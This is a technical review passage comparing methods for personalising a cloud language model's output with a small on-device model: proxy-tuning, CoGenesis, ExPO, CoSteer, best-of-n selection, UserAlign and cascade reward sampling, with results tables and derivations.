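In January 2024, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, presented the same formula as a practical substitute for fine-tuning a large model. They called it proxy-tuning. The two models do not have to come from the same family, but in its basic form the method requires them to share a vocabulary. With Llama 2's 7B pair steering the 70B base model, the results in per cent were:

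| | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B base, proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Maths word problems solved | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

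Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed, on average, 88 per cent of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. It closed 53 per cent of the gap on maths, but beat the 70B chat model on open-ended answers to misleading questions.

Someone who already has a tuned small model would learn more from comparing proxy-tuning with that model alone. By this measure, proxy-tuning achieved 70 per cent of the possible gain on open-ended instructions, 31 per cent on maths and 27 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. These improvements are real, but much smaller than the headline figure of 88 per cent suggests. That figure is also measured from a base model, which often continues a question instead of answering it, so much of the gain consists of learning to behave like an assistant. Commercial cloud models can already do this, so a device model would only have to add what is particular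 to the user.

Other results are more encouraging for personal style. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on maths solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs. The proxy-tuned 13B and 70B models followed this format in over 99.7 per cent of answers, although neither had trained on it. The method can therefore make a very unlikely token the most probable one, which it would also need to do to reproduce a user's habit of signing emails "Tx, M." On the general chat task, the tokens whose probability rose most belonged to stock phrases such as "it's important to". In maths answers, proxy-tuning changed the probabilities of tokens that set up a calculation by 0.131, compared with 0.056 for those of the result.

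Raising the strength of the adjustment, $\alpha$, from 0.2 to 2 made answers to misleading questions steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because a stronger adjustment made the model decline more questions. Adapting to a user's preferences would probably require similar care in choosing the strength, because a strong push towards brevity could start to remove information the user needs.

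Liu and colleagues tested this method on one closed commercial model, GPT-3.5, using multiple-choice questions about recent news. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a half-written answer, so they adjusted only the choice between A, B, C and D. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent. The small model reached only 37.2 per cent on its own, even after further training on articles retrieved for these questions, so a weaker model can still improve a stronger one. However, the experiment tested only the choice of a single letter, which is very different from writing a personal email.

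### Letting a network choose the weights

Proxy-tuning gives every token's log-ratio the same weight. A learned combination can instead rely on the small model for the user's name and on the cloud model for the structure of a speech. Ormazabal and colleagues tried this in 2023, before proxy-tuning. According to Wang and colleagues, Ormazabal's team tuned a small model on private data and trained a lightweight network on both models' logits to steer the large model's output.

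Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to personal context in the second version of CoGenesis. As in the outline version, only the fine-tuned small model sees the personal context. At each step a three-layer network reads the ten highest logits from each model and produces a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The next-token distribution is then a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{fused}}(a) = w\,p_{\text{small}}(a) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{cloud}}(a)$$

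To train the network, the researchers gave both models the same target answers and adjusted the network's parameters to fit those answers. The method does not require an untuned copy of the small model.

Averaging the two models' probabilities always gives a result between them. In the three-food example, a weight of 0.7 on the tuned small model gives steak 0.25, salad 0.37 and tofu 0.38. Steak can therefore never fall below 0.10, however strongly the user dislikes it. Multiplying can push a probability below both models' values, as it did for steak with $\alpha = 2$, so averaging is less vulnerable to extreme ratios but worse at excluding an option. Averaging also keeps the small model's general habits, which using the ratio removes.

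With Qwen models of 72B and 1.8B parameters, GPT-4-turbo gave the following scores out of 10 for texts written for the invented users:

| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 72B model without context | 3.70 |
| Fine-tuned 1.8B model with context | 7.44 |
| Plain average of the two | 7.76 |
| Larger of the two probabilities for each token | 7.90 |
| Learned weights | 8.12 |
| 72B model with context | 8.38 |

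Simply averaging the two models' token scores helped, and learned weights closed most of the remaining gap to the 72B model with context. Across three model pairs and three datasets, learned weights raised the small model's overall score in eight of nine cases and beat the outline version of CoGenesis in seven.

The separate grade for personalisation improved less consistently. It rose in six cases and fell in three. With the original Qwen pair, it rose by 0.44 on the invented users but fell by 0.27 on emails and 0.20 on paper abstracts. Better writing seems to account for part of the overall gain, and a model that has never seen the user's own style sometimes seems to dilute it.

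Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the cloud model has to contribute to the whole answer. The overall score was 7.72 when it contributed to only the first 8 tokens and 7.94 when it contributed to only the first 32, although answers typically ran to more than 500 tokens. These early contributions therefore provided much of the benefit, presumably because the opening sets the plan that the small model follows. Using the cloud model only at the start would also save many round trips between phone and server.

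### When the change does not transfer

When Liu and colleagues used proxy-tuning to adapt Llama 2 to programming, the small model alone did better than the combined models in three of four comparisons. The small model was a 7B model with extensive extra training on code. It solved 68.9 per cent of problems on one benchmark and 53.6 per cent on another, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked. Combining it with the 13B base model lowered these figures to 65.7 and 42.8 per cent. With the 70B base model, they were 70.7 and 50.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in a field.

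Neither founding paper tuned a model to an individual. The *CoSteer* experiments come closer, because they apply proxy-tuning to three personalised writing tasks, with a 1.5B Qwen model steering a 7B one. Each score measures overlap with the text the user really wrote:

| ROUGE-1 | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model without context | 39.81 | 30.15 | 27.64 |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 40.71 | 31.55 | 25.53 |
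| Proxy-tuning | 40.76 | 29.54 | 27.13 |

Proxy-tuning changed the 7B model's score by less than one point in each task, and lowered it in two. With two more overlap measures included, it beat the 7B model on five of nine scores and the fine-tuned small model on a different set of five. These are weak results for a method that needs separate training for each user. They come from a paper proposing a competing method, and a 7B model is a small stand-in for a cloud model, but they are the most direct evidence here on whether proxy-tuning captures personal writing.

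*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) identifies one cause of failure. When the two models' pretrained knowledge differs greatly, proxy-tuning can do worse than either the cloud model or the tuned small model alone. An invented example shows how this can happen. The user likes salad best and tofu second:

| | Steak | Salad | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
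| Untuned small model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Tuned small model | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Fused distribution | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The cloud model and the tuned small model both rank salad first, yet the fused distribution strongly favours tofu. Fine-tuning quadrupled the small model's estimate for tofu, which had been too low. The rule applies the same correction to the cloud model, even though the cloud model hadn't underestimated tofu. Such differences in knowledge matter because much of what a small model gains from fine-tuning may be general knowledge that a larger model already has.

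The remedy in that paper, Intermediate Proxy Tuning, uses another model to guide the small model's fine-tuning. Developers need no access to the cloud model until they deploy the system, which is useful when the provider allows only remote queries. On language modelling, topic classification and question answering, the method raised accuracy by up to 5 per cent over plain proxy-tuning and lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, by up to 6 points. Plain proxy-tuning can perform worse than the small model alone, so an improvement on it does not guarantee that combining the models is worthwhile. None of the three tasks measures how well an answer suits a particular user.

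A second cause is the way the small model is trained. It learns to write good text by itself, but during inference its scores are combined with those of two other models. *CPT* (Consistent Proxy Tuning, 2024) includes these models in the training. The large model and the untuned small model stay fixed while the tuned one learns to make the combined output correct. In the salad example, such training would leave the tofu estimate unchanged because the combined output was already right. This method requires the large model's scores for every training text. With a closed cloud model, the user would have to send her own emails or posts to the provider to get them, which defeats the purpose of keeping those texts on the phone. Wang and colleagues describe a later method, GradOT, that approximates the correction without training the models together.

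### Why ExPO does not fit this setting

The *CoSteer* paper includes ExPO in assistive alignment and describes it as interpolating between the weights of large and small models. ("Weights" is another word for parameters.) ExPO actually works on two versions of a single model, and it extrapolates beyond them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, start with a model's parameters $\theta_0$ before alignment training and $\theta_1$ after it. They then continue in the same direction:

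$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The reasoning is that alignment training usually stops short of the best point, partly because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If the step from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ improved the model, a slightly longer step should improve it further. The "weak" models in the title are $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, which have the same size and structure. The subtraction works parameter by parameter, so it can't be done between a 1B model and a 70B one.

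ExPO raised the win rates of twelve open models with 1.8B to 70B parameters against GPT-4 by up to 4.5 percentage points, after a correction for answer length. In a controlled test, a 7B model trained on 20 per cent of the preference data won 12.9 per cent of comparisons, and ExPO raised this to 21.3 per cent. The same model trained on all the data won 17.3 per cent without ExPO. Extrapolation can also amplify unwanted tendencies learned in training, such as writing long answers.

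A user cannot apply ExPO to a closed cloud model, because ExPO requires reading and changing the model's parameters. Many providers that do publish their models release only the final version, without $\theta_0$. She could apply ExPO to the device model, whose parameters she holds before and after personal fine-tuning, and this might get more out of a small number of examples. But Zheng and colleagues tested only general alignment, where 20 per cent of the data was still about 12,000 comparisons, far more than one person is likely to provide.

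## Steering with and without the user's context: CoSteer

Proxy-tuning represents a user's preferences as the difference between a small model before and after fine-tuning. Changing the prompt can provide a similar comparison without training. At each step, the device runs one small model twice on the same request and prefix, once with the user's personal context and once without it, and compares the two next-token distributions. Because the runs are otherwise identical, any difference comes from the context.

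### A preference signal from two prompts

Let $q_C$ be the device model's distribution with the personal context $C$, and $q$ its distribution without it. The signal for a token $a$ is the log-ratio

$$\Delta(a) = \log q_C(a) - \log q(a)$$

If three years of vegetarian takeaway orders lower the small model's probability for "steak" from 0.5 to 0.1, $\Delta$ is −1.61. If they raise the probability for "tofu" from 0.2 to 0.5, $\Delta$ is +0.92. Tokens unrelated to the user, such as "the", have a $\Delta$ near zero.

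The signal changes as soon as the context does. A user who gives up dairy can add a line to her profile and immediately get different suggestions, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new examples and more training. However, the device has to run its model twice for every token, and that model must be capable enough to use the context.

$\Delta$ measures a token's association with the context, which can differ from the user's preference for it. By Bayes' theorem, if the model were perfectly consistent, the ratio $q_C(a)/q(a)$ would also be the factor by which seeing the token $a$ multiplies the probability of this context. Association and preference usually agree, as when a history full of emails signed "Tx, M." favours that sign-off. But a profile line such as "never suggest chicken" could make a weak model more likely to write "chicken", because the word has just appeared in its input.

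### Steering a single model

Researchers first used this kind of signal to steer a model with its own prompt. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, proposed a closed-form adjustment as an alternative to training on human feedback. With *Linear Alignment*, the adjustment takes a single inference step. Context Steering, by He and colleagues, is conceptually equivalent according to *CoSteer*, which gives one formula for both. Apart from the normalising constant, it is

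$$\log P'(a) = \log P(a) + \lambda\left[\log P_C(a) - \log P(a)\right]$$

where $P_C$ and $P$ are the same model's distributions with and without the context. With $\lambda = 0$ the model ignores the context, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives back $P_C$ exactly. Higher values exaggerate the effect of the context. If asking for a "concise" answer doubles the probability of ending a paragraph, $\lambda = 2$ quadruples it before normalisation.

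In *Amulet*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) replaced the single step with a loop that adjusts each token's distribution many times. They tested four models with 7B or 8B parameters on four sets of questions, asking for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, and scored the results with a reward model. Amulet had the highest score in 75 per cent of the 64 combinations of model, question set and preference, and Linear Alignment in 20 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, putting the instruction in the prompt raised the average creativity score only from 0.33 to 0.34. Exaggerating the instruction's effect raised it to 0.43 with Linear Alignment and 0.56 with Amulet.

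Amulet was less reliable with models small enough for a phone. On one of the question sets, Qwen2-0.5B scored 0.30 for creativity with an ordinary prompt and 0.29 with Amulet, while Llama 3.2 1B improved from 0.27 to 0.35. Whether a very small model responds usefully to an instruction seems to depend on which model it is as well as on its size.

In all three methods, the model that generates the answer must take the user's preferences as input. If that model runs in a data centre, the personal context has to be sent there.

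### CoSteer's algorithm

CoSteer takes the log-ratio from the device model and uses it to adjust the cloud model's distribution. Because both models score the same possible next tokens, the software can add a number computed on the phone to a score computed in the data centre. (This requires a shared vocabulary, or extra software to translate between two different ones.) Algorithm 1 in the paper runs as follows:

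1. The answer $s$ starts empty. The remaining steps repeat for every token.
2. The cloud model computes $P$ from the request and the answer so far, and the server sends the scores to the device.
3. The device model computes $q$ from the same request and answer, and then $q_C$ with the personal context added.
4. The device subtracts the logarithms to get $\Delta$.
5. It sets the starting distribution $\pi_0$ equal to $P$.
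6. It runs a loop $T$ times. Each pass computes a utility for every token and uses it to update the distribution, from $\pi_{t-1}$ to $\pi_t$.
7. The device picks the next token from the final distribution $\pi_T$, adds it to $s$ and sends it to the cloud model.
8. Generation stops at an end-of-text marker or at a maximum length $M$.

In the experiments, step 7 always selected the most probable token, so an adjustment affected the answer only when it changed which token ranked first.

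The utility in step 6 is the paper's Equation 4:

$$u_t(a) = \alpha\left[\log\pi_t(a) - \log P(a)\right] + \beta\,\Delta(a)$$

The first term rewards tokens whose probability has already risen above the cloud model's, which reinforces earlier changes. The second rewards tokens that the personal context makes more likely. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights for the two terms, unrelated to the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of proxy-tuning.

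To preserve the cloud model's writing ability, the researchers subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and $P$. They then apply an algorithm called Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, which chooses whatever would have scored best over all the rounds so far, minus a charge for moving far from the previous choice:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,u_i(a) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)\Big) - \frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})\right]$$

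The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of that charge. A Lagrange multiplier gives an exact solution, as it does for the simpler trade-off between reward and KL divergence. This is Equation 7:

$$\pi_t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}u_i(a) + t\lambda\log P(a) + \frac{1}{\eta}\log\pi_{t-1}(a)}{t\lambda + \frac{1}{\eta}}\right)$$

The default settings are $T = 20$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 10$. The update rule comes from Amulet, which uses the same values of $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$.

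### The loop is a single addition

The paper calls this procedure online learning, a term for algorithms that improve their decisions as new information arrives. However, no new information arrives within one token, because $P$ and $\Delta$ stay fixed through all 20 iterations. It follows directly from the printed equations that the whole loop is equivalent to adding a fixed multiple of $\Delta$ to the cloud model's scores once, although the paper does not draw this conclusion.

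The proof is by induction. Suppose every distribution up to $\pi_{t-1}$ has the form

$$\log\pi_i(a) = \log P(a) + c_i\,\Delta(a) + \text{constant}$$

This holds for $\pi_0$, with $c_0 = 0$. Each utility $u_i$ is then $(\alpha c_i + \beta)\,\Delta$ plus a constant. Substituting these expressions into Equation 7 gives a $\pi_t$ of the same form, with

$$c_t = \frac{\alpha\,(c_0 + \dots + c_{t-1}) + t\beta + c_{t-1}/\eta}{t\lambda + 1/\eta}$$

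Normalising the probabilities removes the constants. With the default settings, $c$ is 0.48 after one iteration, 1.78 after 20 and 2.58 after 100. The final distribution therefore has the same form as the fused distribution in proxy-tuning, with a strength of 1.78 and the two prompts in place of the two versions of the small model.

The invented three-food example shows the effect. The cloud model still favours steak, and the small model's probabilities without and with context are those given earlier for its untuned and tuned versions:

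| | Steak | Salad | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-ratio $\Delta$ | −1.61 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| After 1 iteration ($c$ = 0.48) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| After 20 iterations ($c$ = 1.78) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| After 100 iterations ($c$ = 2.58) | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Salad ranks above steak after one iteration, and tofu overtakes salad at the nineteenth, when $c$ passes 1.75. The additional iterations use no new information about the user and only strengthen the steering in the same direction.

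When $\alpha$ is smaller than $\lambda$, $c$ approaches a limit of $\beta/(\lambda - \alpha)$. By default, the two are equal, so the reward for moving away from the cloud model cancels the penalty for doing so, and $c$ keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of $t$. Given enough iterations, nearly all the probability would go to the token with the largest $\Delta$, however low its probability under the cloud model. In practice, stopping at $T = 20$ provides much of the limit on $c$ that one would expect from the penalty.

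The researchers compared one iteration with 20, using Qwen2.5 models with 7B and 1.5B parameters. They call the one-iteration version LightCoSteer, and its formula is the same single addition, with a strength of 0.48. ROUGE-1 rose from 41.79 to 42.98 for abstracts and from 31.46 to 32.72 for reviews. For topic writing, it fell from 27.33 to 25.93, although two other overlap measures rose.

CoSteer concludes that complex personalisation needs iterative refinement. Its equations support a narrower conclusion, that a steering strength of 1.78 usually worked better than 0.48 for this pair of models. One iteration with $\beta$ raised from 1 to 3.74 would produce the same distributions as the default 20 iterations, apart from rounding errors.

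Other tuning results are also consistent with this. Performance on abstracts levelled off between 20 and 100 iterations, so strengths from about 1.8 to 2.6 did about equally well. Raising either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ above 3 lowered the scores, and either change pushes the strength past 4. Since the five settings together determine the strength, a developer could tune it directly.

The same argument applies to Amulet, whose loop also adds a multiple of a fixed log-ratio. After 20 updates with $\alpha = \lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 10$, Amulet matches the formula for Context Steering with a $\lambda$ of about 4.6. Its advantage over Linear Alignment may therefore come largely from stronger steering. Zhang and colleagues found that most of their runs did best with 40 to 80 iterations and got worse beyond that, which they attribute to overfitting an approximate measure of the user's preferences.

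### Results with five pairs of models

The experiments in *CoSteer* used eight datasets. On CoGenesis, GPT-4o graded the generated texts out of 10. For three LongLaMP tasks (abstracts, reviews and topic writing), the context was the five most relevant earlier texts by the same author. The other four datasets were HelpSteer, TruthfulQA, UltraChat and Personal Preference Eval, with 200 questions sampled from each. For these, the "personal context" was only an instruction to be creative, verbose, concise or uplifting, and the reward model ArmoRM-8B scored the answers.

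These were the overall grades on CoGenesis:

| Cloud and device models | Device model with context | Cloud model without context | CoSteer | Cloud model with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 7.81 | 8.00 | 8.44 | 8.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B | 8.62 | 8.12 | 8.78 | 8.83 |
| Llama 8B and 1B | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.29 | 8.61 |
| Qwen3 8B and 0.6B | 7.85 | 8.27 | 8.62 | 8.96 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 7.85 | 8.31 | 8.52 | 9.09 |

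CoSteer beat both models working separately in four of the five pairs. The pair in the last row most resembles a phone working with a data centre, since one model is more than 50 times the size of the other. For that pair, CoSteer closed 27 per cent of the gap between the cloud model without the user's context and the same model with it, compared with 71 per cent for the 7B and 1.5B pair.

With the Llama models, the overall grade fell from 7.69 to 7.29, although the separate personalisation grade rose from 7.13 to 7.73. The researchers suggest that a 1B model cannot extract the essential points from a long profile. The steering strength may also have been wrong for this pair, because they studied the settings on the abstract task with the Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B models.

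The LongLaMP results were also mixed. By ROUGE-1, CoSteer beat both the device model with context and the cloud model without it in 10 of 15 cases. It was weakest on topic writing, where it scored lower than the cloud model without context in three of the five model pairs. With Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the score fell from 29.01 to 26.75.

CoSteer also scored higher than proxy-tuning on ROUGE-1 in 14 of the 15 cases, but the comparison was uneven. For proxy-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on 1,000 randomly chosen examples of each task, so it learned the task more than any one person's style. They also ran proxy-tuning at a strength of 1, while CoSteer ran at 1.78.

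For the preference instructions, the average scores for "creative" varied widely from pair to pair. (The paper prints two sets of averages for these tasks, and the ones below agree with its scores for the separate datasets.)

| Cloud and device models | Device model with instruction | Cloud model without instruction | CoSteer | Cloud model with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 0.6214 | 0.7058 | 0.7915 | 0.8884 |
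| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B | 0.8884 | 0.7020 | 0.8589 | 0.9017 |
| Llama 8B and 1B | 0.7981 | 0.7038 | 0.8911 | 0.8869 |
| Qwen3 8B and 0.6B | 0.6386 | 0.7597 | 0.7619 | 0.8895 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 0.6386 | 0.7861 | 0.7858 | 0.9095 |

The Llama pair did best here, although it did worst on CoGenesis. A 1B model that handles a long profile poorly can apparently still react usefully to an instruction to be creative, which fits the Amulet result for Llama 3.2 1B.

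With the 0.6B model, CoSteer had almost no effect. Steering the Qwen3 32B model changed the scores for all four preferences by less than 0.01. The paper marks three gains with the 8B model as statistically significant, but all three are smaller than 0.005. The instruction did raise the 0.6B model's own score for "creative" from 0.5710 to 0.6386. Perhaps its log-ratios were too small, or favored the wrong tokens, so they rarely changed the larger model's most likely token.

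In the Qwen2.5 pair with 32B and 7B parameters, the 7B model with the instruction scored higher by itself than the steered 32B model, both for "creative" and for "concise" (0.7693 against 0.7274). The researchers think the larger models overreact to such simple instructions.

### Beating the cloud model with full context

In some tests, CoSteer outscored the cloud model given the full personal context, a setup the paper treats as close to an upper limit. The clearest cases came from the Qwen2.5 32B and 7B pair on METEOR, a word-overlap measure that also counts related word forms and synonyms as matches. On abstracts and reviews, CoSteer scored on average about 14 per cent higher than the 32B model with context. The researchers attribute this to the 7B model gaining more from context on these tasks than the 32B model does.

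Exaggerating the context's effect probably matters more. A model that reads the context in its prompt responds to it at a strength of 1, while CoSteer adds the small model's response at a strength of 1.78. If steering more strongly toward a user's earlier texts increases word overlap, CoSteer can exceed the supposed limit without any benefit from combining two models.

Another baseline in the paper makes it possible to check this. The researchers also tested the Linear Alignment and Context Steering formula, choosing the best of three strengths (1.5, 2 and 2.5) for each task. The results are identical for the two pairs that share the 0.6B model, so they evidently applied the formula to the device model alone. For the 32B and 7B pair, the METEOR scores were:

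| | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model with context | 31.15 | 22.42 | 23.44 |
| 7B model steering itself | 32.98 | 26.38 | 23.66 |
| 32B model with context | 30.10 | 22.77 | 24.25 |
| CoSteer | 33.52 | 26.51 | 24.20 |

On reviews, the 7B model steering itself achieves nearly all of the improvement over the 32B model with context. Adding the cloud model contributes another 0.13 points on reviews and 0.54 points on each of the other two tasks. Someone whose laptop can run a 7B model could get most of the improvement offline.

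The cloud model helps much more when the device model is tiny. Self-steering cut the 0.6B model's ROUGE-1 on abstracts from 42.48 to 31.42, presumably because amplifying a weak model's response to the user's context also amplifies its mistakes. CoSteer with the 32B model scored 43.74. The benefit of the cloud model was less consistent with the 1.5B device model. Self-steering beat CoSteer on two of the three measures for abstracts, but its ROUGE-1 on reviews was only 26.60, compared with 32.72 for CoSteer.

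### When the context is poor or irrelevant

A phone will sometimes retrieve the wrong parts of a user's history. To test the effect of this on the Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B pair, the researchers first replaced their neural retriever with BM25, an older method that ranks texts by matching keywords. ROUGE-1 hardly changed, from 42.98 to 43.08 on abstracts, 32.72 to 31.95 on reviews and 25.93 to 25.47 on topic writing. The 1.5B model's own scores also changed little, so BM25 probably found texts that were nearly as useful.

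In a harsher test, they supplied texts from a different task, such as product reviews when the request was for an abstract:

| ROUGE-1 | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model with irrelevant context | 34.91 | 22.15 | 22.68 |
| 7B model without context | 39.81 | 30.15 | 27.64 |
| CoSteer with irrelevant context | 39.59 | 30.45 | 24.71 |

On abstracts and reviews, CoSteer with the irrelevant texts scored almost as well as the cloud model alone. This is probably because irrelevant text changes the small model's predictions in scattered ways, which seldom change the cloud model's first choice. The score on topic writing fell by nearly three points, but relevant context had also lowered it.

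Context that is wrong but plausible could do more damage. If a family shares one takeaway account, the vegetarian's phone might retrieve her brother's orders, and the log-ratios would then steer the output strongly towards steak. Neither test covers this case, and the algorithm has no way to detect it.

### What human raters thought

The researchers also ran a small human evaluation. Five doctoral students with a background in language technology rated texts for 10 articles from each of the three LongLaMP tasks, 30 in all. They gave separate scores for overall quality and personalisation, on a scale from 1 to 5:

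| | Device model with context | Cloud model without context | CoSteer | Cloud model with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, quality | 3.95 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.45 |
| Abstracts, personalisation | 3.85 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Reviews, quality | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.90 | 4.30 |
| Reviews, personalisation | 3.75 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 4.05 |
| Topic writing, quality | 3.35 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Topic writing, personalisation | 3.50 | 3.55 | 4.15 | 4.25 |

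CoSteer scored higher on personalisation than the cloud model without context on all three tasks, by 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60 points. Overall quality stayed the same on abstracts, rose slightly on topic writing and fell by 0.25 on reviews. Every average is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests rounding, so the smallest differences mean little. With only 10 articles per task, one or two unusual texts could also account for some of the larger differences.

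Topic writing shows the largest gain in personalisation here, although CoSteer reduced word overlap most often on that task. The students may have noticed a resemblance in tone or subject that counting shared words misses. However, they were judging how well each text matched someone else's earlier writing, and the original writers never said which version they preferred.

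## Judging candidates with a small reward model

The device model can also act as a reward model and score text that the cloud model proposes. For a vegetarian user, it only has to recognize whether a recipe contains meat, which is easier than writing the recipe. The proposals can be complete answers, segments of a few words, or single tokens. Smaller pieces give finer control but require more messages between the phone and the server.

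### Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-n, in which the device picks one of $n$ independent answers from the cloud model, works well across a network because the provider only has to return ordinary text and the method needs only one round trip.

Selecting in this way cannot move the answers far from what the cloud model usually writes. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the cloud model scores no higher than $y$. An answer wins only if the other $n-1$ score lower, so if ties are negligible, best-of-n produces $y$ with probability

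$$\pi_n(y) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is its probability under the cloud model. For the winning answer, $F$ has density $nu^{n-1}$ between 0 and 1, and the average of $\log F$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,P) = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ties make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives about 1.835 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) for $n=16$ and 3.17 nats for $n=64$, which requires generating four times as many candidates.

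The number of tokens generated grows in proportion to the number of candidates, $n$. Sixteen recipes of 300 tokens come to 4,800 tokens, of which the user reads 300. If one recipe in ten is meatless, the cloud model must generate 44 candidates to have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one meatless recipe. If the model produces the user's preferred style only once in a thousand answers, 16 candidates have about a 1.6 per cent chance of including it.

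The provider does not find out which answer the device chose unless the conversation continues. If the user then asks how long the dish will keep, the server needs the chosen recipe as context. Sending it reveals at most $\log_2 n$ bits about the choice, or 4 bits for $n=16$, beyond what her question reveals. Over ten such turns the limit is 40 bits. In principle, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, although real choices would reveal much less than the limit.

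### Learning the user's choice from a few comparisons

Best-of-n requires a reward model for this particular user. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, obtain one by asking her to compare pairs of answers. In their method, UserAlign, a small embedding model turns each answer $y$ to a request $x$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. A second list, $\theta$, represents her taste, and the probability that she prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

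$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\theta\cdot[\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start, any $\theta$ up to a fixed length is possible. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the $\theta$ that best explains her choices so far, and takes the answer with the highest score under it.
2. It looks for the rival that could beat this answer by the widest margin under any $\theta$ that is still possible.
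3. If that margin is below a set threshold, it returns the current answer. Otherwise it asks her which of the two she prefers.
4. It discards every $\theta$ that contradicts her reply.

The last step makes the search fast, but it assumes that the user never contradicts herself or taps the wrong answer. One mistake can rule out her real preferences for the rest of the session.

Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 people recruited online. Half chose among 20 GPT-4o answers to a question about food, such as what to cook for dinner, and half among 40 generated images. The table shows how often people who followed their own taste in food preferred the selected answer to GPT-4o's default one:

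| | After 5 comparisons | After 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Same kind of estimate from random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Random answer, no comparisons | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the advantage over random pairs is uncertain after five comparisons and clearer after ten. For images, 20 comparisons gave 82.4 per cent against 79.2. A random answer from the pool lost to the default answer more often than it won, so making the pool diverse lowered its average quality.

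UserAlign would be easy to move to a phone, since GPT-4o already runs remotely and the comparisons could stay on the device. The burden on the user is a bigger obstacle, because a session took about seven and a half minutes, including the final evaluation, and the method starts from scratch with every question. A phone with three years of takeaway orders could start with a good guess at $\theta$, but Pădurean and colleagues leave using past preferences to future work.

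### Scoring one segment at a time

If a recipe for a vegetarian begins with cutting up a chicken, writing the rest is wasted work. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids some of this work by scoring each segment as soon as the large model has written it and replacing it if the score is too low.

The method decides where to cut by measuring how uncertain the large model is about the next token. This uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

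$$H(t) = -\sum_v P(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. A segment ends just before the first token for which $H(t)$ reaches a threshold. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so the cuts usually fall between complete pieces of meaning. The threshold for Llama 7B was 3.0, which with natural logarithms is the entropy of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens.

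The reward model then scores the whole text so far, including the new segment. The software draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the segment if

$$\epsilon < \exp\left(\frac{r-\tau_r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\tau_r$ the target. A segment that reaches the target always passes. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.7$, a segment that leaves the score one point short passes 24 per cent of the time, and one that leaves it two points short 6 per cent. After a rejection the large model writes another segment. The target rises steadily during the answer, because longer texts tend to get higher scores.

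Li and colleagues compared several methods on answers of up to 128 tokens. In the table, a pass is one run of a model:

| Llama 7B | Large-model passes per answer | Reward-model passes per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
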